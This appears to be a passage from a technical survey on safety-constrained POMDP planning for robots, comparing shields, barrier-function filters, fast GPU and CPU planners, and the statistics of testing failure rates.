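Suppose engineers test the cart's sensor on 100 clear corridors and 100 blocked ones, and it gets 15 of each wrong. The 95% interval for each error rate runs from about 8.7% to 23.5%, so the chance of a blockage after a "clear" reading is between 2.3% and 7.1%. With β = 0.95, the shield removes GO, and the cart detours because the sensor has had too few tests. With 10,000 tests of each kind and the same error rates, the range would narrow to 4.0% to 4.5%, and the cart could go.

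The guarantee has two layers of probability. With probability at least λ over the test data, the agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)^H

where γ is the lowest probability that an action approved by the original shield keeps the agent safe for one step. In the cart's case, two 95% intervals give λ = 0.9.

The bound falls quickly with the number of steps. With γ = 1 and β = 0.95, it is 36% after 20 steps. Keeping it at 95% over 20 steps requires β = 0.9974, which needs a sensor good enough to give beliefs that certain.

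Scarbro and Mangal compared the envelope with two simpler shields. One tracks a single belief, treating the estimated error rates as exact. The other is a support-based shield that Carr and colleagues built for reinforcement learning. In TaxiNet, an aircraft follows a runway centre line by camera. In their version of Obstacle, a robot has only three different observations for 50 states. Each run ended in success, in failure, or in a position where the shield blocked every action ("stuck"). The table gives the results over 200 runs for each shield, at the setting where it had the fewest failures.

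| Shield | TaxiNet: failed; stuck | Obstacle: failed; stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Support only | 9%; 91% | 1%; 99% |
| Single belief | 35.5%; 15.5% | 16%; 52.5% |
| Envelope | 25.5%; 21.5% | 5.5%; 80.5% |

The support-based shield does not help on either problem. On TaxiNet its winning region is empty, because too many positions can look alike to the camera and there is no equivalent of the cart's DETOUR. The envelope led to fewer failures than the single belief, but runs got stuck more often. When Scarbro and Mangal chose the settings that gave the most successful runs, the single belief did better on both problems. For an aircraft on a runway or a car in traffic, getting stuck may also be dangerous.

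In TaxiNet tests with simulated camera data, a shield based on conformal prediction failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5% at its most cautious setting. At its least cautious, it failed in 75% and never got stuck. The envelope's lowest failure rate on the same data was 32%, with 46% of runs stuck.

In these tests, a neural network proposed actions, and the shield replaced each blocked one with a random allowed action. A tree search would choose the best allowed action, so success rates might be higher with a planner like POMCP. But on TaxiNet, which has only 16 states, one envelope check took 83 milliseconds, compared with 9 microseconds to check a single belief. A planner with one second per decision could run about a dozen envelope checks, enough to shield the root of the search tree but not the rest of it. On the two larger problems, with 82 and 344 states, the envelope was too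 slow to use.

The guarantee also depends on the error rates staying within their intervals after deployment. Even many tests on clear days provide little information about a camera's error rates in fog.

### A safety filter that runs faster than the planner

All of these shields act once per planning step. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* argues that this puts the designer in a bind. With short steps, the robot reacts quickly but cannot look far enough ahead to gather information. With long steps, it can plan but is slow to avoid danger. The paper splits the work among three controllers:

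- **Reaching the goal.** An ordinary controller steers as if the position were known.
- **Gathering information.** A controller trained by reinforcement learning drives the robot's uncertainty down.
- **Staying safe.** A filter corrects the resulting command when it would make the belief too risky.

The filter uses a control barrier function, whose value is positive while the system is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The closer the value is to zero, the more slowly the filter lets it fall. The value depends on the whole belief, so uncertainty about the robot's position can make it too low even if the most likely position is safe. The filter corrects the action by solving a small optimisation problem, which a computer can do in real time even when more than 10,000 numbers describe the belief.

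The new filter uses conformal prediction to limit the risk over a whole stretch of time, whereas earlier filters of this kind limited it separately at each moment. The designer simulates k independent runs, scores each by how badly it went, and takes the ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest score as the bound. A new run from the same distribution stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The method needs at least 19 runs for δ = 0.05 and 999 for δ = 0.001.

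The guarantee therefore assumes that real runs resemble the simulated ones. The design also requires a continuous-time model of the robot's motion and noise, so it suits a vehicle with known dynamics better than a task with discrete actions, such as RockSample.

The paper reports better safety and more completed tasks than leading constrained POMDP planners in simulation. Its hardware test used a space-robotics platform that started at an unknown position and had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden area. The robot could locate itself on the map only by bumping into the walls.

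## Fitting the planner into the time available

Most of these safety methods have to run within the same time limit as the search. If a robot needs an action every second, time spent on safety calculations leaves less for simulating futures, and fewer simulations make the planner's estimates of both reward and risk less accurate.

### What each method adds to a step

In the table, m is the number of particles in each node and n is the number of states.

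| Method | Work before deployment | Extra work per simulation | Extra memory | If the search stops early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty in the reward | Test runs to tune the penalty | None | None | The plan may be poor, but the penalty has applied throughout |
| Price adjusted during the search | Little | Two more running averages for each cost at every action node on the path, and a price update at the root | Two numbers per action node for each cost | The price may not have settled, so the plan may be over the budget or far under it |
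| Failure limit checked on particles | None | Move and check m particles for each new node | m particles per node | Every node in the tree has passed, but unsampled branches are unchecked |
| Learned critic or failure network | Many simulated runs, then training | One network evaluation for each new node | The network's weights | Risk estimates exist from the first visit, with whatever errors training left |
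| Shield based on the belief support | The winning region, out of up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports | A lookup at each simulated step, or none if the shield acts only at the root | The stored region | The root check is already complete; deeper checks cover only simulated states |

The Lagrange multiplier method needs the least extra computation. In Jamgochian and colleagues' pseudocode, each action node stores an average total cost and an average immediate cost in addition to its visit count and average reward. With one budget, the linear program that mixes nearly tied actions needs at most two of them, so it takes very little time to solve. The method can also save work before deployment. On Light Dark, Jamgochian and colleagues ran an ordinary planner 100 times at each of several fixed penalties, and their constrained planner, using a single setting, did better than the whole resulting curve.

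The particle check adds a lot of computation only for a planner that doesn't already keep full particle sets. PFT-DPW moves m particles for every new node anyway, so checking them adds one pass through the list. Computing the CVaR of the immediate cost, as Pariente and Indelman do, also requires sorting the particles by cost.

### One second of simulations

Sheng and colleagues ran 40,000 POMCP simulations per step. Without a shield, this took between 0.09 and 1.54 seconds, or roughly 26,000 to 440,000 simulations per second, depending on the problem. A worked budget can therefore assume:

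- 40,000 simulations in a one-second step;
- five actions at every decision;
- ten equally likely observations after each action;
- a search that gives 80% of a node's visits to the action it favours and 5% to each of the others.

A branch two steps deep consists of an action, an observation and a second action, so there are 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 of them. The table shows how many simulations reach each kind of branch and how well they can measure its failure rate. The last column gives the highest failure rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with seeing no failures.

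| Branch | Simulations | Standard error if the true risk is 5% | Highest risk consistent with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured action both times | 2,560 | 0.4 percentage points | 0.1% |
| Favoured action once | 160 | 1.7 percentage points | 1.9% |
| Another action both times | 10 | 6.9 percentage points | 26% |

If the planner spread its simulations evenly, each branch would get 160. With that many, a branch with a true risk of 7% would appear to meet a 5% limit about one time in five.

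The uneven spread of simulations across actions is a problem for safety because the planner needs the alternatives most when its favoured action turns out to be too risky. It then has to choose among branches with 160 simulations or only 10, and the branches whose simulations happened to include no failures look safest.

Adding a safety penalty leaves time for almost all 40,000 simulations. The particle check leaves time for only about 3,700, assuming that a simulation without the check takes ten simulator calls and that these calls take up the whole second. With 100 particles per node and a nine-step rollout, the check raises this to 109 calls per simulation. The 3,700 simulations come to about 15 per two-step branch if the search spreads them evenly, although each new node has 100 particles of its own.

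A network that takes a millisecond per belief allows at most 1,000 simulations, or four per branch. The planner can still work with so few because its risk estimate comes from training rather than from counting failures. Applying Sheng and colleagues' factored shield throughout the tree took between 0.4 and 2.2 times as long as plain POMCP, which would allow 18,000 to 100,000 simulations. But the shield can block an action only if the branch contains an unsafe state, and a branch with 160 particles has a 20% chance of missing a hazard that has a 1% probability.

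Looking one step further divides the simulations in each branch by 50. A planner that runs 20 times as many simulations therefore can't search one step deeper at the same precision, but it can cut the standard errors at the same depth by a factor of 4.5.

### Splitting the search between processors

*HyP-DESPOT* speeds up DESPOT by running it on the CPU and GPU at once. DESPOT suits parallel computation because it simulates a batch of scenarios at each new node, whereas POMCP runs simulations one at a time.

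Several CPU threads search the same tree. To steer them to different branches, the planner adds an exploration bonus to each action's upper bound and temporarily lowers the score of any observation branch that a thread is already exploring. When a thread reaches a leaf, the GPU simulates every action in every scenario there in parallel, then runs the default policy from each result. If the simulator has independent parts, such as 20 pedestrians, the GPU can also simulate those in parallel.

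The HyP-DESPOT paper measures speed by the size of the tree built in a fixed time. HyP-DESPOT's trees were 344 times larger than DESPOT's for a robot crossing a partly unknown map and 297 times larger for two robots sharing a RockSample map. With the GPU alone, they were 143 and 119 times larger. On the map problem, HyP-DESPOT did better with a quarter of a second per step than DESPOT did with ten seconds.

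The speedup was only 15-fold for driving through a crowd. That problem has more than 10¹¹² possible observations, so scenarios soon end up in separate branches and the GPU has little to process in parallel. With a tenth of a second per step, DESPOT could handle only 100 scenarios and had a collision rate of 0.00177. With 1,000 scenarios, the rate was 0.00061 for HyP-DESPOT and 0.00050 for the GPU-only version, about the same given the noise. The lower collision rate therefore seems to come mostly from using more scenarios, not from the parallel tree search.

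### Averaging over actions instead of maximising

Bellman's equation takes a maximum over actions, and POMCP has to try every action at a node before it can repeat one. If a problem has 3,025 actions, 40,000 simulations give each action an average of only 13 visits at the root.

Reference-policy planners avoid this by changing the objective. The designer supplies a reference policy π₀, which can be as simple as choosing at random, and the planner maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, divided by a constant η. This problem has an exact solution:

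V(b) = (1/η) ln Σₐ π₀(a | b) exp(η Q(b, a))

The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to π₀(a | b) exp(η Q(b, a)). The value is now an average over the reference policy's actions, so the planner can estimate it by sampling some of them.

For the cart with a collision penalty of 50, GO is worth 0, DETOUR 4 and LOOK 5.76. With a uniform reference policy and η = 1, the solution chooses LOOK 85.1% of the time, DETOUR 14.6% and GO 0.3%. It still sometimes enters the corridor blind because it is penalized for deviating from the reference policy, which chooses GO a third of the time.

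Kim and Kurniawati (2025), in *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming*, remove this bias by using each solution as the next reference policy. If the cart's values stayed fixed, a second round would raise the probability of LOOK to 97% and lower that of GO to about one in 100,000. They prove a bound on the final error that depends on the average of the sampling errors across rounds. The bound for older methods depends on the largest error, which is a disadvantage when most branches have few samples.

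Another of their bounds has a term that more rounds do not reduce:

γδQ_max / (1 − γ)

Here Q_max is the largest possible return and δ is the largest distance from a reachable belief to the nearest belief the planner has stored. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the tests, even a δ of 0.01 makes this term 99% of Q_max.

The new planner did much better than that bound suggests. In one test, a drone had to cross a maze about 100 steps long while avoiding danger zones, and could find its position only by touching landmarks. It reached the goal in 71% of 100 runs with one second of planning per decision and 94% with 15 seconds. POMCP never exceeded 13%, and the routine that proposes actions for the new planner succeeded in 29% of runs when used alone. In a helicopter rescue that takes at least 150 steps, the new planner succeeded in 58% of runs with one second per decision and 90% with ten.

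### VOPP

VOPP, the planner in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, runs this kind of search entirely on a GPU. It stores the tree in three large tables, one each for belief nodes, action nodes and the current preference for each action. Each pass works as follows:

1. Sample tens of thousands of start states from the belief (up to 60,000 in the tests).
2. Move them all forward together, choosing actions at random according to the current preferences, and add any new nodes to the tables.
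3. At the depth limit, estimate the remaining value with a simple rule.
4. Update the preferences one level at a time, from the bottom of the tree to the root.
5. Increase the depth limit by one and repeat.

VOPP's simulations never wait for each other, because choosing an action only requires a random draw from stored numbers. HyP-DESPOT's threads, by contrast, have to coordinate their updates to a shared tree. But VOPP needs a simulator that can process a batch of states at once, and for continuous actions or observations the designer must choose a fixed set of samples in advance.

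The table shows average discounted rewards over 200 runs, on a laptop with a GPU.

| Planner | Unknown map, 0.01 s | Unknown map, 1 s | Two-robot RockSample, 0.05 s | Two-robot RockSample, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 8.8 | 11.9 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 3.1 | 9.3 | 19.2 | 47.9 |
| DESPOT | 0.3 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| POMCP | −2.1 | −0.5 | −9.7 | 6.7 |

The paper says VOPP is at least 20 times as efficient as HyP-DESPOT, based on RockSample, where VOPP scored slightly higher in 0.05 seconds than HyP-DESPOT did in one second. On the unknown map, VOPP's score after 0.01 seconds was close to HyP-DESPOT's after one second. The comparison used tuned settings for VOPP and POMCP but the published ones for HyP-DESPOT, which may have widened the gap. VOPP also handled a version of RockSample with 3,025 actions, on which the other three programs crashed.

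In a separate test, VOPP planned for a robot crossing a hall with 300 people, who may walk towards it out of curiosity. The penalty was 200 for bumping into someone and 1 for each step. With one second of planning per step, the robot always crossed the hall, but its average number of bumps per trip rose from 0 when everyone was shy to 0.8 when everyone was curious. The paper calls this increase marginal, but 0.8 bumps per trip would be unacceptable in most public places.

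*VOiLA* extends VOPP to simulators that are themselves neural networks, which a GPU can also evaluate in large batches.

### When a GPU is the wrong tool

*Vec-QMDP* points out a weakness in GPU planners. A GPU runs threads in groups that execute the same instruction together. If one traffic scenario requires the car to yield and another to overtake, the group must run the two pieces of code one after the other, and much of the hardware sits idle.

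Vec-QMDP runs only on the CPU, where each core can apply one instruction to several numbers at once. It builds its trees 227 to 1,073 times faster than a leading serial planner and can search more than 10,000 possible futures in 14 milliseconds. The driver model is coarse, with nine possible two-second manoeuvres and an eight-second horizon.

Much of the speed comes from the QMDP assumption that the true state becomes fully observable after the first action, which lets each scenario have its own tree with no communication between trees. But as with POMCP when it uses widening alone, the planner assigns no value to gathering information and underestimates later risk, and more samples would not correct this.

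### Seeing further with fewer simulations

Liang and colleagues use motion planning that can produce tens of thousands of collision-free paths per second. Their planner, ROP-RAS3, samples a state from the belief, picks a useful destination such as a landmark or the goal, and treats the whole path there as one action, so a tree only a few decisions deep can cover hundreds of steps.

They compared it with a version of POMCP that chooses among paths from the same motion planner. Each result covers 30 runs, and the second column gives the fewest steps needed to reach the goal if nothing were uncertain.

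| Problem | Fewest steps | Planning time per decision | ROP-RAS3 simulations per decision | Success, ROP-RAS3 | Success, POMCP with paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark | 8 | 0.1 s | 3 | 97% | 77% |
| Two-dimensional maze | 100 | 1 s | 43 | 90% | 0% |
| Four drones chasing a target | 20 | 1 s | 47 | 90% | 67% |
| Rearranging a shelf with a robot arm | 300 | 8.9 s | 100 | 70% | 10% |

The planner is written in Python, and a faster programming language would allow more simulations. The current counts are far too low to estimate a failure rate. Even if all 43 simulations in the maze followed the same plan without a failure, the plan could still have a 6.7% risk of failure.

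Cai and Hsu (2021) shorten the search with learned networks in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*. Their planner extends LeTS-Drive by continuously training the networks on its own decisions while it uses them. A value network estimates the value beyond depth D, which reduces the search from order |A|ᴴK to |A|ᴰK, where |A| is the number of actions, H the full horizon and K the number of scenarios. With their nine driving actions, cutting the search from six steps to three makes it 729 times smaller. The planner then relies on what the network has learned to account for any danger beyond the third step.

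### Faster estimates of tail risk

CVaR takes more samples to estimate than an average. Suppose that a run's total cost always lies in a range of width w. A standard bound says that the CVaR estimated from n runs is too low by more than

w √( 5 ln(3/δ) / (αn) )

with probability at most δ. For the worst 10% of cases and 95% confidence, the 160 simulations in a typical two-step branch give an error of 1.13w, which is no information at all. The favoured branch's 2,560 simulations give 0.28w.

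In *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) get more samples by simulating with a faster sensor model and then correcting for the difference. The correction depends on ε, a limit on how far apart the two models' cost distributions can be. In the worst case, a fraction ε of the true runs could have the highest possible cost. Suppose costs run from 0 to 100, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, and the worst 30% of runs under the faster model have an average cost of 20. The true CVaR is then at most (0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 100) / 0.5 = 52. A similar argument gives a lower bound. If one action's lower bound is above another's upper bound, the planner can discard the first.

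In tests, a single Gaussian replaced a sensor model made of several. This made computing the bounds for fixed sequences of actions about 21 times faster on Light Dark, 9 times on Laser Tag and 8 times on a pushing task. For a policy that reacts to observations, tested only on Light Dark, it was about 5 times faster. The bounds separated a safe route from a dangerous one every time.

These routes were very different, though, and the bounds are weak when ε is large. Once ε reaches α, the upper bound is the highest possible cost. The estimated ε was between 0.20 and 0.53 in tests with α = 0.5. A designer who cares about the worst 5% of cases would need a much closer match between the models. The method also saves time only if simulating the sensor takes longer than simulating the motion.

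### Combining speed with a constraint

None of the planners in the parallel, reference-policy or long-horizon groups enforces a budget or a failure limit. HyP-DESPOT, VOPP, Vec-QMDP, ROP-RAS3, LeTS-Drive and Kim and Kurniawati's planner penalize collisions in the reward. Pariente and Indelman's bounds compare policies by their tail cost but do not keep that cost below a limit.

Two of these ideas, learned networks and long actions, have constrained versions. Moss et al. and Parthasarathy et al. use learned networks to shorten the search while limiting failure probability or cost, and COBeTS combines long actions with a penalty on cost. Combining the other ideas with constraints looks feasible, but nobody seems to have published it.

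HyP-DESPOT is the easiest to adapt. The bisection method for DESPOT leaves about a quarter of a second for each search, and HyP-DESPOT already plans well in that time on the unknown map.

In VOPP, storing cost estimates would add one column to the table of action nodes. Adjusting the Lagrange multiplier on cost would be harder, because all the simulations in a pass run together, so the multiplier could change only between passes. A search that reaches depth 30 would update it 30 times, compared with CC-POMCP's 40,000 in the worked budget. Each update would use far more data, so the planner could take much larger steps, but it would have few chances to correct a bad one.

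Reference-policy planners could use a shield more directly. Their solution never chooses an action to which the reference policy gives zero probability, even when each solution becomes the next reference policy. A shield could therefore set the probability of each forbidden action to zero before the search starts, and the planner would never simulate those actions.

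## Testing a constrained planner

A planner can finish its search on time and still violate its safety requirement. Running it through many complete episodes and counting the violations tests this directly.

### A test procedure

1. State the requirement per episode, for example "at most 1% of trips include a collision". A risk of 0.1% per step sounds small, but over 100 steps it adds up to 9.5%.
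2. Write a test simulator that is separate from the one the planner searches with.
3. Tune the planner on one set of random seeds and test it on another.
4. For each episode, record the total reward, the total cost, any violation, whether the agent finished its task, and how often the planner had no permitted action.
5. Run an ordinary planner with a tuned collision penalty from the same starting states, with the same planning time.
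6. Repeat with half and double the planning time, and with half and ten times the particles.

A test that reuses the planner's own simulator can reveal search errors but not modelling errors. Parthasarathy and colleagues use one model for search and another simulator to train their safety critic. The test simulator is a third model that represents the real world, so it should draw on different data where possible. It should also use a finer time step, because a robot can clip an obstacle between two decisions.

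Violations mean little without the completion rate. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* reran two planners that adjust a price on cost, 100 times each, on a task where the robot finds its position by measuring its distance to an antenna. CPOMCPOW never entered the forbidden area and CPFT-DPW entered it once, but neither ever reached the goal. On a version of Light Dark, the results depended heavily on the time step that the planners used in their simulations:

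| Planner | Time step | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW | 1 | 72% | 69% | 40% |
| CPOMCPOW | 0.1 | 52% | 86% | 47% |
| CPFT-DPW | 1 | 90% | 35% | 35% |
| CPFT-DPW | 0.1 | 66% | 79% | 56% |

The shorter step lets the planner react faster but reduces how far ahead it plans. The comparison used the settings from the planners' original paper with a different reward and cost, so more tuning might have improved the results in every row.

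The penalty-based planner in step 5 should get as much tuning as the constrained one. Moss and colleagues gave their penalty-based planner the same network and search settings as ConstrainedZero. For the cart, penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000 lead to GO, the LOOK plan and DETOUR, respectively, so a sweep of only 10 and 1,000 would miss the LOOK plan and make the constrained planner look better than it is.

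Step 3 uses fresh seeds because a setting can show no violations by luck. For example, if a designer tries 20 settings, each with a true failure rate of 3%, and runs 100 episodes of each, there is a 62% chance that at least one setting shows no violations.

Step 6 shows where errors come from. If violations fall when the filter has ten times as many particles, the filter was too small, and if they fall only with more planning time, the search was too short. Running the planner several times from the same starting belief with different seeds also shows whether the first action depends on chance.

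### How many episodes are enough

If n independent episodes pass without a violation, the highest failure probability consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

A hundred clean episodes therefore give an upper bound of about 3%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 clean episodes, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. With 100 steps per episode and one second of planning per step, 2,995 episodes take 83 hours, or under three hours on 32 processors. In parallel tests, the designer should fix the number of simulations per step, because a planner with a time limit completes fewer simulations on a busy processor and performs worse.

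A test that allows no violations often rejects good planners. A planner with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation. A better test of a 1% limit runs 1,950 episodes and allows up to 12 violations. It gives the same 95% confidence, and the 0.5% planner passes about 80% of the time. The designer has to choose these numbers in advance, because stopping early after a run of good results invalidates the confidence level.

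Most published safety results rest on far fewer episodes:

| Test | Episodes | Episodes with a violation | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded POMCP, each benchmark problem | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| PushBox, with the strictest belief check | 20 | 0 | 14% |
| C-MCTS, windy grid | 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| ConstrainedZero, collision avoidance (target 1%) | 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| ConstrainedZero, Light Dark (target 1%) | 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
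| ConstrainedZero, carbon storage (target 5%) | 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| LeTS-Drive, simulated crowds | about 1,000 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Crowd navigation by Gupta and colleagues | 1,200 | 0 | 0.25% |

Small tests also rank planners unreliably. With 100 episodes per planner, the difference between zero and five violations is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

When the designer knows what causes the failures, starting every test episode with the hazard present reduces the number of episodes needed. A cart following the LOOK plan should collide on 15% of trips when the corridor is always blocked, because the sensor misses the pallet that often. A clearly higher rate means that the filter or the search is causing additional collisions. Multiplying the measured rate by the 20% chance of a blockage gives the overall collision rate, and 1,000 such trips estimate it as precisely as about 5,700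 ordinary ones. The method does not test for hazards that the designer has not thought of.

### Safe averages and bad runs

A planner can keep its average cost within budget and still have some runs with very high costs. If costs are never negative and the average is ĉ, up to a fraction ĉ / x of runs can cost x or more. With a budget of 0.05, half of all runs could cost 0.1, or one run in 2,000 could cost 100, with the rest costing zero. In the second case, a test of 100 runs would have a 95% chance of measuring an average cost of zero.

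Parthasarathy and colleagues found a milder case on RockSample. A search with a well-chosen fixed penalty on cost kept its average cost close to the limit but exceeded the limit in many of its 100 episodes. C-MCTS had an average cost even closer to the limit and fewer violations, so average cost alone would have ranked the two wrongly.

A test report should therefore include the share of runs over budget and the CVaR, the average cost of the worst runs. Pariente and Indelman use a bound on CVaR, due to Thomas and Learned-Miller, that needs only the largest possible cost b. Sort the n observed costs as Z₁ ≤ ⋯ ≤ Zₙ and set Zₙ₊₁ = b. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

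CVaR_α ≤ b − (1/α) Σᵢ (Zᵢ₊₁ − Zᵢ) · max(0, i/n − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) − (1 − α))

where i runs from 1 to n. Suppose every run cost nothing. For the worst 10% of cases and 95% confidence, 1,000 runs bound the CVaR at 39% of b, and 100 runs give a bound of b itself, which is no information. In this special case it is better to count. After 100 clean runs, at most about 3% of runs cost anything, so the worst tenth averages at most 30% of b.

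### When the model is wrong

Model error is the largest gap between a guarantee and deployment, because nearly every guarantee assumes the model is correct. Designers' confidence often comes from simulated tests anyway. The barrier-function filter in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* guarantees safety over M sensor readings with probability (1 − δ)^M. In one task, the robot took five readings a second for up to ten seconds with δ = 0.1, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a full ten seconds is only 0.5%. The robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of simulated runs, but those rates are only as reliable as the simulator.

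The test is to change the world and leave the planner's model alone. For the cart with a budget of 0.05, the collision rates are:

| The real corridor and sensor | LOOK plan | GO blind 11.8% of the time, otherwise LOOK |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled: 20% blocked, 15% of pallets missed | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 25% blocked | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| 25% of pallets missed | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| Both changes | 6.3% | 8.5% |

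The mixture earns more reward because it uses the whole budget, which leaves no room for error. It is useful to report the point at which a plan exceeds its budget. The LOOK plan stays within 5% until a third of corridors are blocked or the sensor misses a quarter of pallets. If the engineers cannot rule out higher values, they should plan with a tighter budget.

**Sensor models.** Sensor errors may depend on each other, so changing the error rates is not enough. Suppose the cart could look three times. If the errors were independent, three "clear" readings would reduce the chance of a blockage to 0.14%. If the sensor misses a black pallet every time, the chance is still 4.2%, about 30 times higher. The test simulator should therefore include runs in which the sensor repeats its mistake, as well as delayed and missing readings.

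**Transition models.** These tests vary wheel slip, braking distance and delays between a command and its effect. In the windy-grid test of C-MCTS, for example, the search had no model of the wind. Combinations matter too, because a longer braking distance may be harmless until sensor data also arrives late.

**Models of other agents.** Simulated pedestrians should sometimes ignore the robot, change direction suddenly or walk towards it. The crowd shield designed by Sheng and colleagues especially needs this test, because it sets its margin from recent errors and the margin will be too small just after a sudden change. Parthasarathy and colleagues warn that a training simulator that underrepresents minority groups may give inaccurate cost estimates and lead to harm. A crowd model with no wheelchair users could have this problem.

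Hardware tests catch errors that nobody thought to simulate, but they are slow. The space-robotics demonstration of the barrier-function filter showed that a controller trained in simulation could work on a real platform, but it covered a few runs, far too few to estimate a failure rate.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| What the logs show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The price on cost keeps swinging during a search | The step size is too large, or the cost estimates are noisy | Shrink the steps as the search goes on; start from the previous decision's price |
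| The planner is too cautious at the root | Unsafe rollouts or exploratory moves inflate the cost estimates, or the price started too high | Use a safer default policy; compare the estimated cost with fresh simulations of the chosen plan |
| The estimated risk suddenly drops to zero | The filter has lost every particle that contained the hazard | Replay the same history with 100 times as many particles |
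| The average cost is safe but single runs are very bad | The requirement limits only an average | Limit the failure probability or the CVaR instead |
| No action is permitted | The limit is impossible from here, or the particles include a state that should not be there | Check the belief, then the fallback |

Some swinging is normal when the best policy mixes two plans, as the cart's does. It becomes a problem if the final action depends on when the search stops.

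A Lagrange multiplier that falls too slowly can be mistaken for one that is stuck. On the largest RockSample grid in their main comparison, Parthasarathy and colleagues found that CC-MCP searched deeply but earned little reward, and they suggest that its multiplier was probably stuck at a local maximum. That explanation is doubtful, since Lee and colleagues proved that the function the multiplier minimises has no local minimum that isn't also global. A multiplier that jumps after one high cost estimate and then falls slowly would produce the same result. Plotting the multiplier against the number of simulations would distinguish the two explanations.

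### When no action is permitted

Published systems respond to an empty set of actions in different ways:

| System | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | Raises its limit to the lowest estimated risk among the actions tried | The agent may accept a risk far above the target |
| XPOMCP | Takes a default safe action | The action may not be safe from every state |
| The cost-blocking baseline in the CC-POMCP tests | Picks an action at random | It kept far exceeding its budget |
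| Barrier-function filter | Keeps the robot still; after a second without new information, moves in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest | Escape is not guaranteed |
| Shielded POMCP | No published rule | The designer has to add one |

In theory, a shielded POMCP agent never needs a fallback, because every belief support in the winning region has at least one permitted action. If the shield permits no action, this suggests that the support represented by the particles is outside the winning region. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that missing particles make a shield too permissive. Extra particles can also make it too strict. For example, if a filter adds altered copies of its particles and one of them is an impossible state, the shield could reject every action.

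ConstrainedZero's fallback rule is the best general choice of these, since it still uses the risk estimates. Standing still works for a robot alone in a room but not for a car on a motorway. The barrier-function paper's guarantee no longer holds once no safe command exists, and other guarantees have similar conditions. The designer should count each use of the fallback as a breach of the requirement, even if nothing goes wrong. The fallback should also be tested separately, by starting episodes from beliefs that leave no permitted action.

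### Software

Three packages cover most needs. POMDPs.jl, a Julia package, provides a common way to define problems, write solvers and run simulations, while the planners are separate packages. It is still gaining solvers, and the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Introducing POMCGraphSearch.jl* announced that POMCGS, the offline method that You and colleagues compared with DESPOT, had joined the recommended ones. Python users can reach POMDPs.jl through a companion package.

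pomdp_py is a Python library with POMCP, a version of it that works with other belief representations, and exact value iteration for small problems. It has no constrained planner. The latest release in pomdp_py's *Changelog* dates from March 2024. An earlier entry shows why a test report should name the software version: until December 2020, the library ignored the initial visits and values that POMCP's preferred actions are supposed to receive.

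The newest is *POMDPPlanners* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026), a Python package for comparing planners. It includes nine test problems, most with configurable danger areas, and reports confidence intervals, CVaR and violation rates alongside the average return. It can tune each planner automatically and resume interrupted experiments, and it identifies every simulation by its full settings and random seed. It can also save an animation of each episode, which is useful because an agent with zero obstacle hits may never have moved. The paper's example runs 100 episodes, but a designer should run more to support any safety claim.

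POMDPPlanners includes POMCPOW, PFT-DPW, ConstrainedZero and planners for iterated CVaR, but none that enforces a cost budget. Its documentation gets some names wrong, such as expanding the "PFT" in PFT-DPW as "Progressive Function Transfer" instead of "particle filter tree". The documentation's POMCP example uses weighted particles, unlike the original algorithm. Users should check that a planner reproduces published scores before relying on it.

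ConstrainedZero has public code in two languages, including Moss and colleagues' own version in the Julia package BetaZero.jl. Lee and colleagues' code for CC-POMCP is also public and extends Silver's POMCP code. Sheng and colleagues built their shielded planner as a prototype extension of PRISM, a tool for verifying probabilistic models.
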